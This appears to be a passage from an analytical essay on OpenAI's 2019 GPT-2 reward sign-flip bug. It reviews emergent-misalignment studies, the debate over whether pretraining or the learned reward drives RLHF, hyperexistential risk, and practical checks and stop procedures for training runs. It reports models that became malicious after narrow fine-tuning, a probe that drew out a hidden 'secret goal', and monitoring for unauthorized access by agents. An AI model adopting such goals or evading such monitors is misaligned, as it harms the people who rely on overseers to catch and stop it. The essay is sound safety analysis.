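### Undoing the effect

Wang and colleagues took a copy of GPT-4o that insecure code had made misaligned and trained it on secure code. About 120 examples brought its misalignment rate down to 0.1%, which was a single ambiguous answer. Training on correct health advice for the same number of steps brought it down to 0.5%, even though health had nothing to do with the original problem. (The paper gives 35 steps of four examples each, which would be 140 examples. OpenAI gives 30 steps, which does make 120.)

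The repaired model retrained on secure code was less likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on health advice. Similarly, in the toy calculation, correct health answers remove the villain but leave the model bad at cars. Some broader forms of misbehavior hadn't fully returned to normal after 180 steps of retraining. The team reports this repair only for a model misaligned by supervised fine-tuning, so it is unclear whether the reinforcement learning models would recover as easily.

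### Replications and disputes in 2026

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar features in four open-weight models from outside OpenAI. Strengthening single features raised misalignment to as much as 62% in well-behaved models, and adjusting features in misaligned models brought them nearly back to normal. The researchers then searched a million web documents from an open pretraining collection for text connected with these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. This supports the idea that the characters come from pretraining. The evidence would be stronger if a model pretrained without such stories turned out to be harder to misalign.

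Researchers usually find these features in models that are already misaligned, so the features might reflect the misalignment without having caused it. Two papers address this by studying models before the harmful training. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) extracts the persona directions before any misaligned model exists and compares them with random ones. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's internal activity on a test question before narrow fine-tuning could predict how aligned its answer would be afterwards. The starting model therefore seems to influence which unrelated questions get misaligned answers, as well as whether any do.

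Researchers disagree partly about what happens to the model's characters. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, a follow-up to the original work, examines features that become less active in misaligned models. Reactivating some of them restored good behavior, so the model may be losing its helpful character as well as gaining a harmful one. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) raises another possibility, that harmful fine-tuning damages the model's ability to keep characters distinct and consistent. The paper proposes testing whether the assistant can shift toward a villain without this damage. If it can't, misalignment is more than a switch from one intact character to another.

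*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) questions how robust the phenomenon is. Its experiments produced misalignment from narrow fine-tuning, but the result depended heavily on seemingly minor properties of the training data. Realignment at first took only a few good examples, as in OpenAI's work. Most of this quick recovery came from a difference in response length, and once the researchers removed that difference, the models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. Wang and colleagues don't describe a control for length in their repair experiment, so part of the quick recovery they saw could have the same cause.

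Wang and colleagues had already found limits to the effect. When they fine-tuned GPT-4o on flawed material written by people, such as vulnerable code from public repositories, fewer than 1% of its answers were misaligned as long as it stayed coherent. A helpful-only version of GPT-4o became more misaligned while staying coherent, but it had given misaligned answers 7% of the time before fine-tuning, and harmless human-written data had a similar effect on it. So narrow bad training doesn't always make a model malicious, and the result depends partly on the starting model.

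*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) says the reason for the broad change is still contested, partly because differences between studies make it hard to test the explanations against one another. It offers a common benchmark that pairs each harmful fine-tuning with a matched harmless one and measures capability, coherence and eight kinds of misbehavior. The persona explanation is probably the best supported, but its evidence is much stronger for supervised fine-tuning than for the reinforcement learning runs that most resemble GPT-2's.

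## What the episode says about pretraining as the reason RLHF works

Researchers disagree about which part of RLHF is responsible when it produces a well-behaved model. According to the pretraining-prior explanation, RLHF works mainly because the policy stays close to a model of human text, so even a flawed reward can't take it far from what people write. Others think RLHF works because the learned reward captures human judgments well enough. The 2019 run is relevant to both explanations because OpenAI's bug reversed the reward and apparently left the policy's tie to human text in place.

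### The case for crediting pretraining

Korbak and colleagues come close to stating the explanation. They point out that reinforcement learning without a KL term causes language models to degenerate, and that some methods that minimize a KL divergence without reinforcement learning work about as well as RLHF. They conclude that divergence minimization, "not the reward maximisation aspect", seems to account for RLHF's success.

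The divergence in this argument is between the policy and a target distribution that already includes the reward, so flipping the reward produces a bad target. The argument therefore favors a certain form of objective, but doesn't show that closeness to the pretrained model is enough.

A related idea is that RLHF conditions a predictive model, so that it writes the text it would predict given that people approve of it. Korbak's doctoral thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), separates two versions. The weaker one is that the formula for the best policy can be read as Bayes's rule. The stronger one, the "RLHF conditioning hypothesis", is that the policies people actually train are best understood as conditional models. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), an analysis of the safety of such models, leaves open whether fine-tuning selects a conditional of the pretrained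 model or turns the model into something that no longer works by prediction. According to the paper, nobody yet understands when RLHF does which.

The flipped run seems to have gone much further than conditioning on a single human judgment would. Labelers rejected three of every four continuations, so most rejected text was ordinary. If explicit text made up 1 in 22,000 continuations and labelers always rejected it, it would make up 1 in 16,500 of the rejected ones. GPT-2 instead wrote almost nothing but explicit text, which took many rounds of optimization with a fairly small $\beta$.

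Byrnes (2023) makes a broader claim in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, a post on AI risk. He calls RLHF "just a fine-tuning step" and thinks most of a language model's behavioral inclinations come from pretraining. He says this in passing, while contrasting language models with brains, and doesn't argue for it.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) develop the idea at much greater length in *The Persona Selection Model*, applying the persona explanation of emergent misalignment to AI assistants in general. In their account, later training brings out and refines one of the characters learned in pretraining, the Assistant. They credit the idea to earlier writers, including Andreas, janus and Shanahan. Part of their evidence is a test in which researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about not revealing its secret goal. The model continued with a plan to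 make paperclips, a stock example in writing about dangerous AI. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that any part of Claude's later training rewarded that goal, so the goal presumably came from pretraining text.

Anthropic is unsure how complete the account is, and it doesn't imply that a model trained on human text will be good. The characters that training can select include malicious ones. Anthropic summarizes the theory by saying that human-like behavior "appears to be the default", but human-like behavior includes cruelty as well as kindness.

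### The case for crediting the reward

In the successful sentiment runs, labelers preferred the tuned model to the untuned one on 88% of excerpts. Closeness to the reference model alone is hard to accept as the explanation, because the untuned model is the reference model. Staying close may explain why tuning didn't ruin the prose, but the improvement had to come from the reward.

Ziegler and colleagues believe that the quality of their data, which came from human judgments, was the limiting factor in their experiments. *Aligning AI with Shared Human Values* gave an early reason to think that networks could learn such judgments. It introduced ETHICS, a test of everyday moral judgment, and found that the language models of the time had a "promising but incomplete" ability to predict what people consider right and wrong.

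The essay Byrnes was answering, by Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, is also closer to this side than one might expect. They put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%. The passages Byrnes quotes rest on developers' power to reshape a network through training. One reads, "When it comes to AIs, we are the innate reward system." Byrnes disputes much of the essay but says he might agree with a narrower claim, that the RLHF reward captures the preferences of human adults well.

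The two views overlap. The reward model started as a copy of the reference model, so a good reward depends partly on a good prior.

### The argument from the bug

The flipped run supports an argument against the strongest form of the pretraining-prior explanation:

1. The policy started from the same kind of model of human text as the successful runs.
2. Training still penalized it for moving away from that model.
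3. The bug reversed the reward.
4. The policy wrote fluent text of the kind labelers had instructions to reject.
5. Therefore, closeness to human text doesn't by itself make a model's output acceptable.

Premise 1 is fairly safe to assume. Ziegler and colleagues don't mention a special starting model for this run, and the argument would work with any size of GPT-2.

The reversal in premise 3 comes directly from the paper. But the reward model also had to be good, because flipping one that had learned nothing would have pushed the policy in an arbitrary direction. GPT-2 instead ended up producing the category of text that the instructions singled out. This is decent evidence that the reward model had learned the labelers' rule, so this failure partly supports the view that a learned reward can capture human judgments.

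The KL penalty may have made the content worse. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, notes that the penalty keeps the policy near the region where the reward model was trained, and the scores there are mostly right. With the sign flipped, those scores reliably steered the policy toward bad text. Without the penalty, the policy might have collapsed into harmless nonsense instead.

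The premise about the penalty is the weakest, because the penalty's sign is a reconstruction and OpenAI never published the divergence the policy reached. If the divergence were 40 nats instead of 10, the factor per token would be about 5 instead of about 1.5. Text could still be grammatical at that distance, but a defender of the explanation could reasonably deny that the policy had stayed close to the original model.

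The only evidence for the fourth premise is the paper's description of one run. A single good counterexample is still enough to refute a claim that closeness is always sufficient, but not to estimate how often closeness fails.

### How close is close enough

Whether closeness protects the content depends on the distance. Suppose the reference model writes some kind of text with probability $p$ and the policy writes it with probability $q$. The divergence is then at least

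$$q \ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

so a limit on the divergence is also a limit on $q$. The table gives the largest share of its output that a policy could devote to a rare kind of text.

| KL divergence | Text the reference model writes 1 time in 22,000 | Text it writes 1 time in 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 nats | 2% | 0.8% |
| 1 nat | 14% | 7% |
| 5 nats | 57% | 30% |
| 10 nats | 100% | 58% |

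A policy within 0.1 nats of its reference model can't produce much harmful text that the reference model rarely produces, whatever its reward. That guarantee no longer holds at 10 nats, OpenAI's target for the sentiment task. The pretraining explanation is therefore right for small distances, but OpenAI needed a fairly large one to make GPT-2 write positive text.

### GPT-2 was a raw text model

A defender of the pretraining explanation can reply that the bug tested a poor prior, because GPT-2 had learned only to predict web pages and novels and had not been trained to be helpful or decent. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the reference policy in RLHF today is often a model already fine-tuned, with supervision, on example answers.

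If the better-behaved model writes explicit text once in 100 million tries, a policy needs 18.4 nats to write only explicit text, compared with 10 nats if the model writes it once in 22,000 tries. Even at the lower rate, a run with a 10-nat target could produce explicit text 58% of the time.

With a fixed $\beta$, the rarity of explicit text in the starting model protects the policy only until the reward outweighs it. Suppose the flipped reward favors explicit text over ordinary text by 4 points. Explicit text becomes more common than ordinary text when $\beta$ falls below 0.4 for the raw model, and below 0.22 for the better-behaved model. At $\beta = 0.15$, a policy trained from the better-behaved model would write about 3,800 explicit continuations for every ordinary one. A good starting model therefore allows the penalty to be about half as strong, but training still needs a penalty and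 a reward with the right sign.

The reply also weakens the explanation it is meant to support. If the reference model is decent because people chose its example answers, its decency is partly due to those choices and not only to human text in general. The explanation is stronger if the decency comes from pretraining. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* describes one way to instill it there, called conditional training, in which a model learns to predict internet text along with a score for how well people would like it. The resulting models followed human preferences more often, and resisted attempts to provoke bad output better, than models trained on those preferences only in fine-tuning.

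The 2019 paper contains an unplanned test of the starting model. In the summarization experiments, Ziegler and colleagues ran preference training on both the original GPT-2 and a version that had first been trained on reference summaries with supervised learning. They then checked 30 summaries per dataset for accuracy.

| Model | Accurate summaries of Reddit posts | Accurate summaries of news articles |
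|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| GPT-2 with preference training | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| GPT-2 with supervised training | 8 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| GPT-2 with both | 11 of 30 | 20 of 30 |

The behavior of the trained model depended heavily on which model preference training started from. Starting from plain GPT-2 produced a model that copied whole sentences, 71% of the time for Reddit and 98% for news, and copied sentences are usually true. Starting from a supervised model lowered those figures to 6% and 30%, because that model had learned to paraphrase, which it did badly. Labelers preferred the copying model in 80% of comparisons on Reddit posts and 74% on news.

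These results support both sides a little. The prior strongly affected what preference training could achieve, as the pretraining view would lead one to expect. But the model with more training on human summaries was the less truthful one. Ziegler and colleagues describe what the untuned and supervised models wrote as "natural, plausible-looking summaries that are often lies", which is a case of human-like text with bad content and no sign error anywhere. (Each run collected its own labels, so the reward models also differed, and 30 summaries is a small sample.)

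### The failure was a familiar kind of writing

Another reply is that the pretraining view predicts this result. GPT-2 wrote the sort of scene found in many self-published novels, rather than inventing a new kind of badness. Marks and colleagues suggest asking what sort of character would respond to a given input in a given way, and in this run the obvious answer is the narrator of an explicit romance.

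This is a fair point, and it has some practical value, since people can anticipate failures that resemble things other people have written. But predicting that the output will be recognizably human is different from predicting whether anyone would want it. The prediction is also weak evidence for the pretraining view in particular. Anyone who accepts the formula for the best policy would expect a flipped reward with a working penalty to select from what the reference model already writes, even if they attribute good behavior entirely to the reward.

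### A flipped reward is not a slightly wrong one

The most serious reply is that the explanation was about ordinary RLHF, not about a reward that strongly favors the wrong outputs. In ordinary RLHF, the reward is roughly right but has errors, and the prior is supposed to limit the damage from those errors.

The formula for the best policy supports this. Suppose a reward model mistakenly scores some bad kind of text one point above ordinary text. At $\beta = 0.4$ this multiplies the bad text's odds by 12, so text with a probability of one in 22,000 rises to about one in 1,800. At $\beta = 0.15$ it rises to one in 28. If the text started at one in 100 million, the smaller $\beta$ raises it only to about one in 127,000. The flipped run isn't evidence against this form of the explanation, because its reward was wrong about everything.

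Even a small reward error can act like a reversal in training, though. If it changes the sign of a continuation's advantage, the policy learns the opposite of what it should about that continuation. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) estimates, for each continuation, the smallest change to the reward model's parameters that would flip this sign, and uses the result to measure how far to trust the score.

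Suppose that true advantages and the reward model's errors are independent and normally distributed. If the errors are half as large as the advantages, about 15% of continuations get the wrong sign, and if they are equally large, 25% do. OpenAI's bug gave every continuation the wrong sign. Scattered errors largely cancel over many updates, but errors that all favor the same kind of text don't, so the policy is rewarded for text that should be penalized, much as GPT-2 was in 2019.

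### An experiment with both signs

One run isn't enough to determine how much each factor contributes at ordinary settings. A better test would be to train the same policy with the correct reward and with the flipped one, across a range of $\beta$ values, and measure content and fluency separately. The table shows what the strong form of each view predicts.

| Reward | KL penalty | If closeness to human text does the work | If the learned reward does the work |
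|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Very strong | Fluent, ordinary fiction | Fluent, ordinary fiction |
| Flipped | Very strong | Fluent, ordinary fiction | Fluent, ordinary fiction |
| Correct | Moderate | Fluent and cheerful | Fluent and cheerful |
| Flipped | Moderate | Fluent and still mostly acceptable | Fluent, but what labelers reject |
| Correct | None | Garbled, with the cheerfulness lost | Readable and cheerful |
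| Flipped | None | Garbled | The lowest-rated text, garbled or not |

With a very strong penalty, the policy hardly changes under either reward, so the results can't distinguish the views. The informative cases are the flipped reward with a moderate penalty and the correct reward with no penalty. OpenAI's two published results fall in or near these cases, and each is hard for one view to explain. The flipped run produced text that labelers reject, and the mock sentiment run without a penalty produced gibberish. The second result is less decisive because the reward came from a review classifier, and someone who credits the reward can say that the classifier never captured human judgment well enough. A mixed view, in which the penalty preserves the language and the reward selects the content, predicts both results.

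Comparing the signs at a single $\beta$ could mislead. In the earlier toy example, cheerful word salad overtakes cheerful prose when $\beta$ falls below 0.13, but foul word salad overtakes explicit prose only below 0.05. At $\beta = 0.1$, the correct reward would produce gibberish and the flipped reward would produce fluent English. This happens because explicit prose already scores close to the minimum in that example, whereas cheerful prose scores well below the maximum. The numbers are invented, but a real reward model could easily have the same asymmetry, so the experiment should cover the full range of $\beta$ for each sign.

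Some details of the design matter too:

- $\beta$ should stay fixed within a run, and the reward model should stay frozen. OpenAI's controller would otherwise change the penalty in response to the reward, and online labels would change the reward in response to the policy.
- Judges who had no part in training the reward model should rate the content. Other readers should rate grammar and sense alone. The reference model's own probabilities are a poor measure of fluency, because the penalty trains the policy to do well on them.
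- Each cell needs several random seeds. Ziegler and colleagues used five for their learning curves on the mock task.
- A further set of runs should use a reward model trained on shuffled labels. If the policy does as well with it as with the real one, closeness is doing the work.

Repeating the whole grid with a better-behaved reference model would test the reply about raw text models by showing how far the boundary of $\beta$ moves.

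### Parts of the experiment that exist

Recent studies have made some of these comparisons. Zhao and colleagues varied the strength of the penalty while keeping the reward's sign correct, in a small setting where the penalty wasn't strictly necessary. Coefficients of 0.1 and 1 gave essentially the same results as no penalty. They also point out that any penalty creates a tradeoff near the end of training, because making bad outputs less likely than they are under the best policy lowers the total reward, including the penalty. If the reference model occasionally writes bad text, the trained model keeps a little of that tendency even when the reward is correct.

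*Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges* (2025) studies how to train models in languages with relatively little text. Fluency was the main goal, but none of the training methods optimized it directly. In the reinforcement learning runs, other language models scored responses on qualities such as correctness, safety and conciseness. A judge of overall quality may have rewarded good prose a little, but most of any fluency in the results had to come from elsewhere, such as the starting model. The two-sign experiment would also need a reward that measures something other than fluency.

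*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) varied the prior by adding different kinds of writing about AI to the pretraining data, then measured how often the resulting models behaved in misaligned ways. The rate was 45% for the ordinary model, 51% with extra text about misaligned AI, and 9% with extra text about well-behaved AI. So pretraining data can strongly affect behavior without any reward, which is the best recent support for the pretraining view among these studies.

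However, even the fivefold improvement would offer little protection against a reversed reward. If those rates were the probabilities of a misaligned answer, a policy that gave only misaligned answers would be 0.8 nats from the ordinary model and 2.4 nats from the improved one. Both are far below the 10 nats that OpenAI allowed GPT-2.

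## How costly a sign error can be and how to catch one

A better reward model normally makes the trained policy more useful, but it also makes a reversed sign more harmful. If the reward model has learned exactly what people want, it gives its lowest scores to the text they most want to avoid, and training on the reversed score teaches the policy to produce that text.

A simple model shows how closely the benefit and the harm are linked. Suppose that, across the reference model's continuations, the reward score and the true quality are both normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and that their correlation is $c$. The best policy at a KL divergence of $d$ nats then has an average quality of

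$$\pm\, c\sqrt{2d}$$

with a plus for the correct reward and a minus for the flipped one. At 10 nats, a reward model with a correlation of 0.5 raises quality by 2.2 standard deviations if the sign is right and lowers it by 2.2 if the sign is wrong. With a correlation of 0.9, both figures are 4.0. Cutting the KL target to 2.5 nats would halve the harm, but also the benefit. (Real scores probably aren't normally distributed that far from the average, so the figures are only illustrative.)

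### Outcomes worse than extinction

*Separation from hyperexistential risk* (Yudkowsky, 2017) applies the argument to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can. Yudkowsky calls a risk hyperexistential if the outcome would be worse than quickly killing everyone. If designers gave an AGI a function $V$ that exactly represented human values, a single sign error could make it maximize $-V$ instead, and it would have all the information it needed to find the outcomes people would hate most.

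Yudkowsky thinks most simple goals would "merely" kill everyone if a powerful system pursued them, so few errors would produce an outcome worse than death by chance. A calculator that correctly adds 17 and 17 is close in design to one that answers −34, and people simply try to prevent the error. He thinks trying to prevent errors may also be the best anyone can do about ordinary extinction risks. But because the worst outcomes are so bad and so specific, he wants designers to stay well away from any system that could identify them.

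The labelers' rule about explicit text is a small example of the problem. The reward model learned from that rule to give explicit text the lowest scores, and the bug then trained GPT-2 to seek the lowest scores.

### Decoys and other remedies

Yudkowsky considers having the AGI maximize $V + W$, where $W$ is a decoy term that makes the worst possible event something harmless, such as a piece of paper with a particular string on it. If a cosmic ray reversed the sign, the AGI would fill the universe with these papers, which would be no worse than filling it with paperclips. He rejects this version because an AGI that can design its own successor would see that the papers matter only because of $W$, and would leave $W$ out of the successor. A possible fix is to pick an event that would sometimes happen anyway and that nobody minds, and to give it a weight small enough that the AGI puts little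 effort into preventing it.

GPT-2 couldn't redesign itself, so a decoy might have worked quite well in 2019. Suppose OpenAI had given a score of −10 to any continuation that mentions a kettle, and the reference model mentions kettles as often as it writes explicit text. In the earlier toy example, explicit text scores −4 and $\beta$ is 0.4, so the best flipped policy would favor kettles over explicit text by about three million to one. With the correct sign, the decoy's only effect would have been to stop the model from mentioning kettles. The reference model must already write the decoy occasionally, because PPO learns only from the policy's own samples.

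The forum user Anirandis, who started the 2020 discussion of the GPT-2 bug, points out that a decoy works only if the error reverses the whole reward. The 2019 bug apparently reversed the score but not the KL term, whose sign changed twice. If the code had added the kettle rule after the score changed sign, training would have penalized kettles and still rewarded explicit text.

Anirandis also quotes a remedy from Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher. Let $U$ be a measure of quality between 0 and 1, and let $X$ be a trivial feature that the system can set to 1 or −1. The system is trained on the product $XU$, which reaches both its maximum of 1 and its minimum of −1 when quality is perfect. Reversing the sign therefore changes only the trivial feature. For GPT-2, $X$ could have been 1 for a continuation that ends in an exclamation mark and −1 for one that ends in a period. The remedy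 wouldn't help if the reward model itself had learned to rate text backwards, because $U$ would then be high for the worst text.

Yudkowsky's preferred solution for early AGI is never to represent human values completely, and in particular to leave out what people consider worse than death. People labeling training examples could give death and everything worse the same "bad" label. This is harder than it sounds. In the 2019 setup, labelers treated every continuation they didn't choose the same way, but the reward model could still learn to rank explicit text below sad text because labelers rejected explicit text more consistently. Yudkowsky acknowledges that a simple error might still recover the hidden ranking.

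### Reasons to worry less

One participant who replied to Anirandis in *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug* thought that an AI trained from scratch on a reversed objective would most likely fail to learn anything, which had happened to them many times. They estimated a chance of less than one in a million that such a system would kill everyone before people noticed the error.

GPT-2 could already write English before it was trained on the reversed objective, though, and the reversed reward only redirected that ability. The same participant considered a sign error more plausible in a system that already knows a lot about the world before its designers insert a goal, but doubted that anyone would build AGI that way. RLHF falls somewhere between that approach and training from scratch on a reward. A language model acquires most of its knowledge before it receives any reward,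 but the reward then changes its behavior over many rounds, which gives people time to notice an error.

Another participant argued that everything about an AGI would have to be nearly perfect except for the one sign, and put the probability of that near zero. This argument is less reassuring given that the 2019 bug came from a refactor. People refactor code that already works, so when they introduce a mistake, everything else is likely to be right.

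The KL penalty also limits the harm, as the formula above shows, but in this run it kept the output coherent enough to be offensive.

The best reply is that developers can discard a model that is still in training. OpenAI lost only a night's training, and the model could affect the world only by writing short passages of fiction. (If labelers were reading the output, the error was also bad for them, which the paper doesn't mention.) But developers will discard a bad model only if somebody looks at it. Anirandis later worried more about errors after deployment, such as a programmer reversing the meaning of a setting in a database that the system is still learning from.

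The estimates in the discussion varied widely. One participant started at roughly 1 in 3,000 for a catastrophe of this kind and came down to about 1 in 30,000 after hearing the argument that people would notice the error and turn the system off. This participant still wouldn't dismiss the risk, partly because a sign flip had already happened once at a major AI company. The participant who gave the one-in-a-million figure expected more sign errors, but none with a large effect. According to another answer in the same discussion, a sign-flipped reward could end up in control only if there were "just no checksums on the process". The GPT-2 run can't settle this disagreement because it was a single harmless case, but it does show that a sign error can survive a whole run at a capable lab, despite whatever checks OpenAI had in 2019.

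### The Andon cord

Toyota bases its production system partly on *jidoka*, which it translates loosely as "automation with a human touch". A machine that detects a fault stops by itself, and a worker who sees one can stop the assembly line by pulling a cord. A signboard called an *andon* lights up to show where the problem is. Toyota traces the idea of *jidoka* to Sakichi Toyoda, the founder of the Toyota Group, who in 1896 developed a device that stopped a loom when a thread broke.

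According to Toyota's own description, quoted in Lean Blog's *What Toyota’s 1992 Booklet Says About Stopping the Line* (2026), pulling the rope immediately lights a numbered lamp that calls the supervisor, and the line stops when it reaches the next "fixed position". In a reply to a reader of Toyota UK's *Andon*, the company explains that the team leader has some time to deal with the problem, and that the line stops if the problem isn't solved.

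OpenAI's idea makes sense because the labelers were probably the only people reading the output that night, and they could send back only the number of the continuation they chose. For summarization, Ziegler and colleagues suggest asking people to describe a text's problems in words instead of comparing texts. The labelers could have used a similar comment box to warn OpenAI about the output, if someone had been awake to read it.

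In online runs, OpenAI's program already paused whenever too few labels had arrived, so the labelers could have halted training by not answering. Presumably nobody had told them this, and one freelancer stopping work would have made little difference while others continued.

A cord would have worked with some delay, because labels typically came back about 30 minutes after the policy wrote the samples. If the run took eight hours, the policy went through about 120 rounds in those 30 minutes, or 6% of the run. Labelers could have saved most of the night's training, though the policy might already have learned to write explicit text before anyone pulled the cord.

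False alarms would have been a problem if a single pull of the cord stopped the run. The reference model sometimes writes explicit text too, so one explicit continuation doesn't indicate a bug. Toyota's procedure suggests alerting a researcher at the first pull and pausing the run automatically if nobody responds. A mistaken pause would only leave some computers idle for a while.

### Checks that need no labelers

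A programmer can test the sign before training by running the code on a known good continuation and a known bad one, and confirming that the good one gets the higher total reward. The test has to use the total reward that PPO receives. A test of the reward model alone would have passed in 2019, since nothing suggests that the reward model was wrong.

A single pair could mislead, because the reward model makes mistakes. But the authors had labeled at least 50 example comparisons to teach the labelers the task. The continuation the authors chose should get the highest total of the four in clearly more than 25% of these examples if the sign is correct, and in fewer if it is flipped.

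The sign of the KL term needs its own test. The policy and the reference model are identical at the start, which makes the term zero for every text, so the programmer has to test it with invented probabilities. With $\beta$ at 0.15, raising the log-ratio from 0 to 3 should lower the total reward by 0.45. The faulty code would probably have passed this test, because its KL term still seems to have worked as a penalty, but the comparison of good and bad texts would have exposed the bug.

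Neither test detects a sign lost later, when PPO turns the total reward into a loss to minimize, but a short training run with a known reward does. OpenAI already had one in its mock sentiment task, which needs no human labels and should raise the classifier's score. Repeating that run after each refactor would have revealed any reversed sign in the code it shared with training on human labels. Ziegler and colleagues don't say whether they did this.

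During training, the program should log the reward model's score and the KL divergence separately. In the toy example, the total reward starts near 0 and rises to 0.97 for the best policy under the correct objective, but to 1.35 under the flipped one. Someone watching only the total would think the faulty run was going better. The reward model's scores end at 1.42 and −3.37 respectively, which makes the error obvious.

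Researchers can also use the raw score to stop a run automatically, which matters if they are asleep. OpenAI normalized the score to start with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so the average over one batch of 1,024 continuations has a standard error of only about 0.03. Chance alone would almost never trigger a rule that pauses the run when the average falls below −0.2, even with about 1,950 batches in a run.

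The program must compute this average before applying the rule about periods. If 30% of the reference model's continuations lacked a period in the right place and so received −1, the average after the rule would start at about −0.3. The automatic stop would then halt every good run in its first round.

### Errors that also reverse the log

If the program changed the score's sign before both training and logging used it, the logged average would *rise* from 0 as the output got worse, and the automatic stop would never trigger. The table shows how each check performs when the sign error is in different parts of the code.

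| Check | Score reversed after logging | Score reversed before logging | Total reward negated inside PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good and bad text before training | Detects | Detects | Misses |
| Average raw score | Detects | Misses | Detects |
| Average total reward | Misses | Misses | Detects |
| KL divergence | Misses | Misses | Probably detects |
| Labelers compare policy with reference model | Detects | Detects | Detects |
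| Reading samples | Detects | Detects | Detects |

OpenAI's controller would hold the KL divergence near its target in the first two cases, but probably not in the last, where the penalty becomes a bonus.

The two checks that work in every case have people judge the text directly, and no sign in the code can reverse their judgment. These checks also need very little data. A policy as good as the reference model would win three or fewer of 20 head-to-head validation queries only about 0.1% of the time.

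Reading samples takes even less effort. A researcher who read 20 continuations after rounds 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 1,024 would read 220 continuations, or about 4,000 words, over the whole run. The early readings are the most valuable, because the policy quickly learned to write explicit text. If the run took eight hours, the first 50 rounds were over in about 12 minutes, so someone could have read a page of their output before going to bed.

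### Who can halt a run now

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development, not only before release, for any model that reaches the company's "Critical" capability threshold. An internal advisory group recommends deployment safeguards, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a faster procedure for stopping individual runs. Automated monitors examine a model's internal activity, actions and reasoning, and OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concerning finding. For the most serious alerts, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. As with Toyota's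 cord, the run stops unless somebody resolves the problem in time. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models.

OpenAI announced this in August 2026, along with a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment. According to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026), the pause was the first time the company had halted any part of AI development over safety concerns.

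OpenAI requires the monitoring when its more capable models use tools during reinforcement learning or evaluations, and uses it to detect behavior such as unauthorized access and data theft. The requirement wouldn't cover a text-only run like the one in 2019, and OpenAI doesn't list a reversed reward among the problems. In the announcement, OpenAI makes its own teams responsible for pausing a run and doesn't mention labelers.
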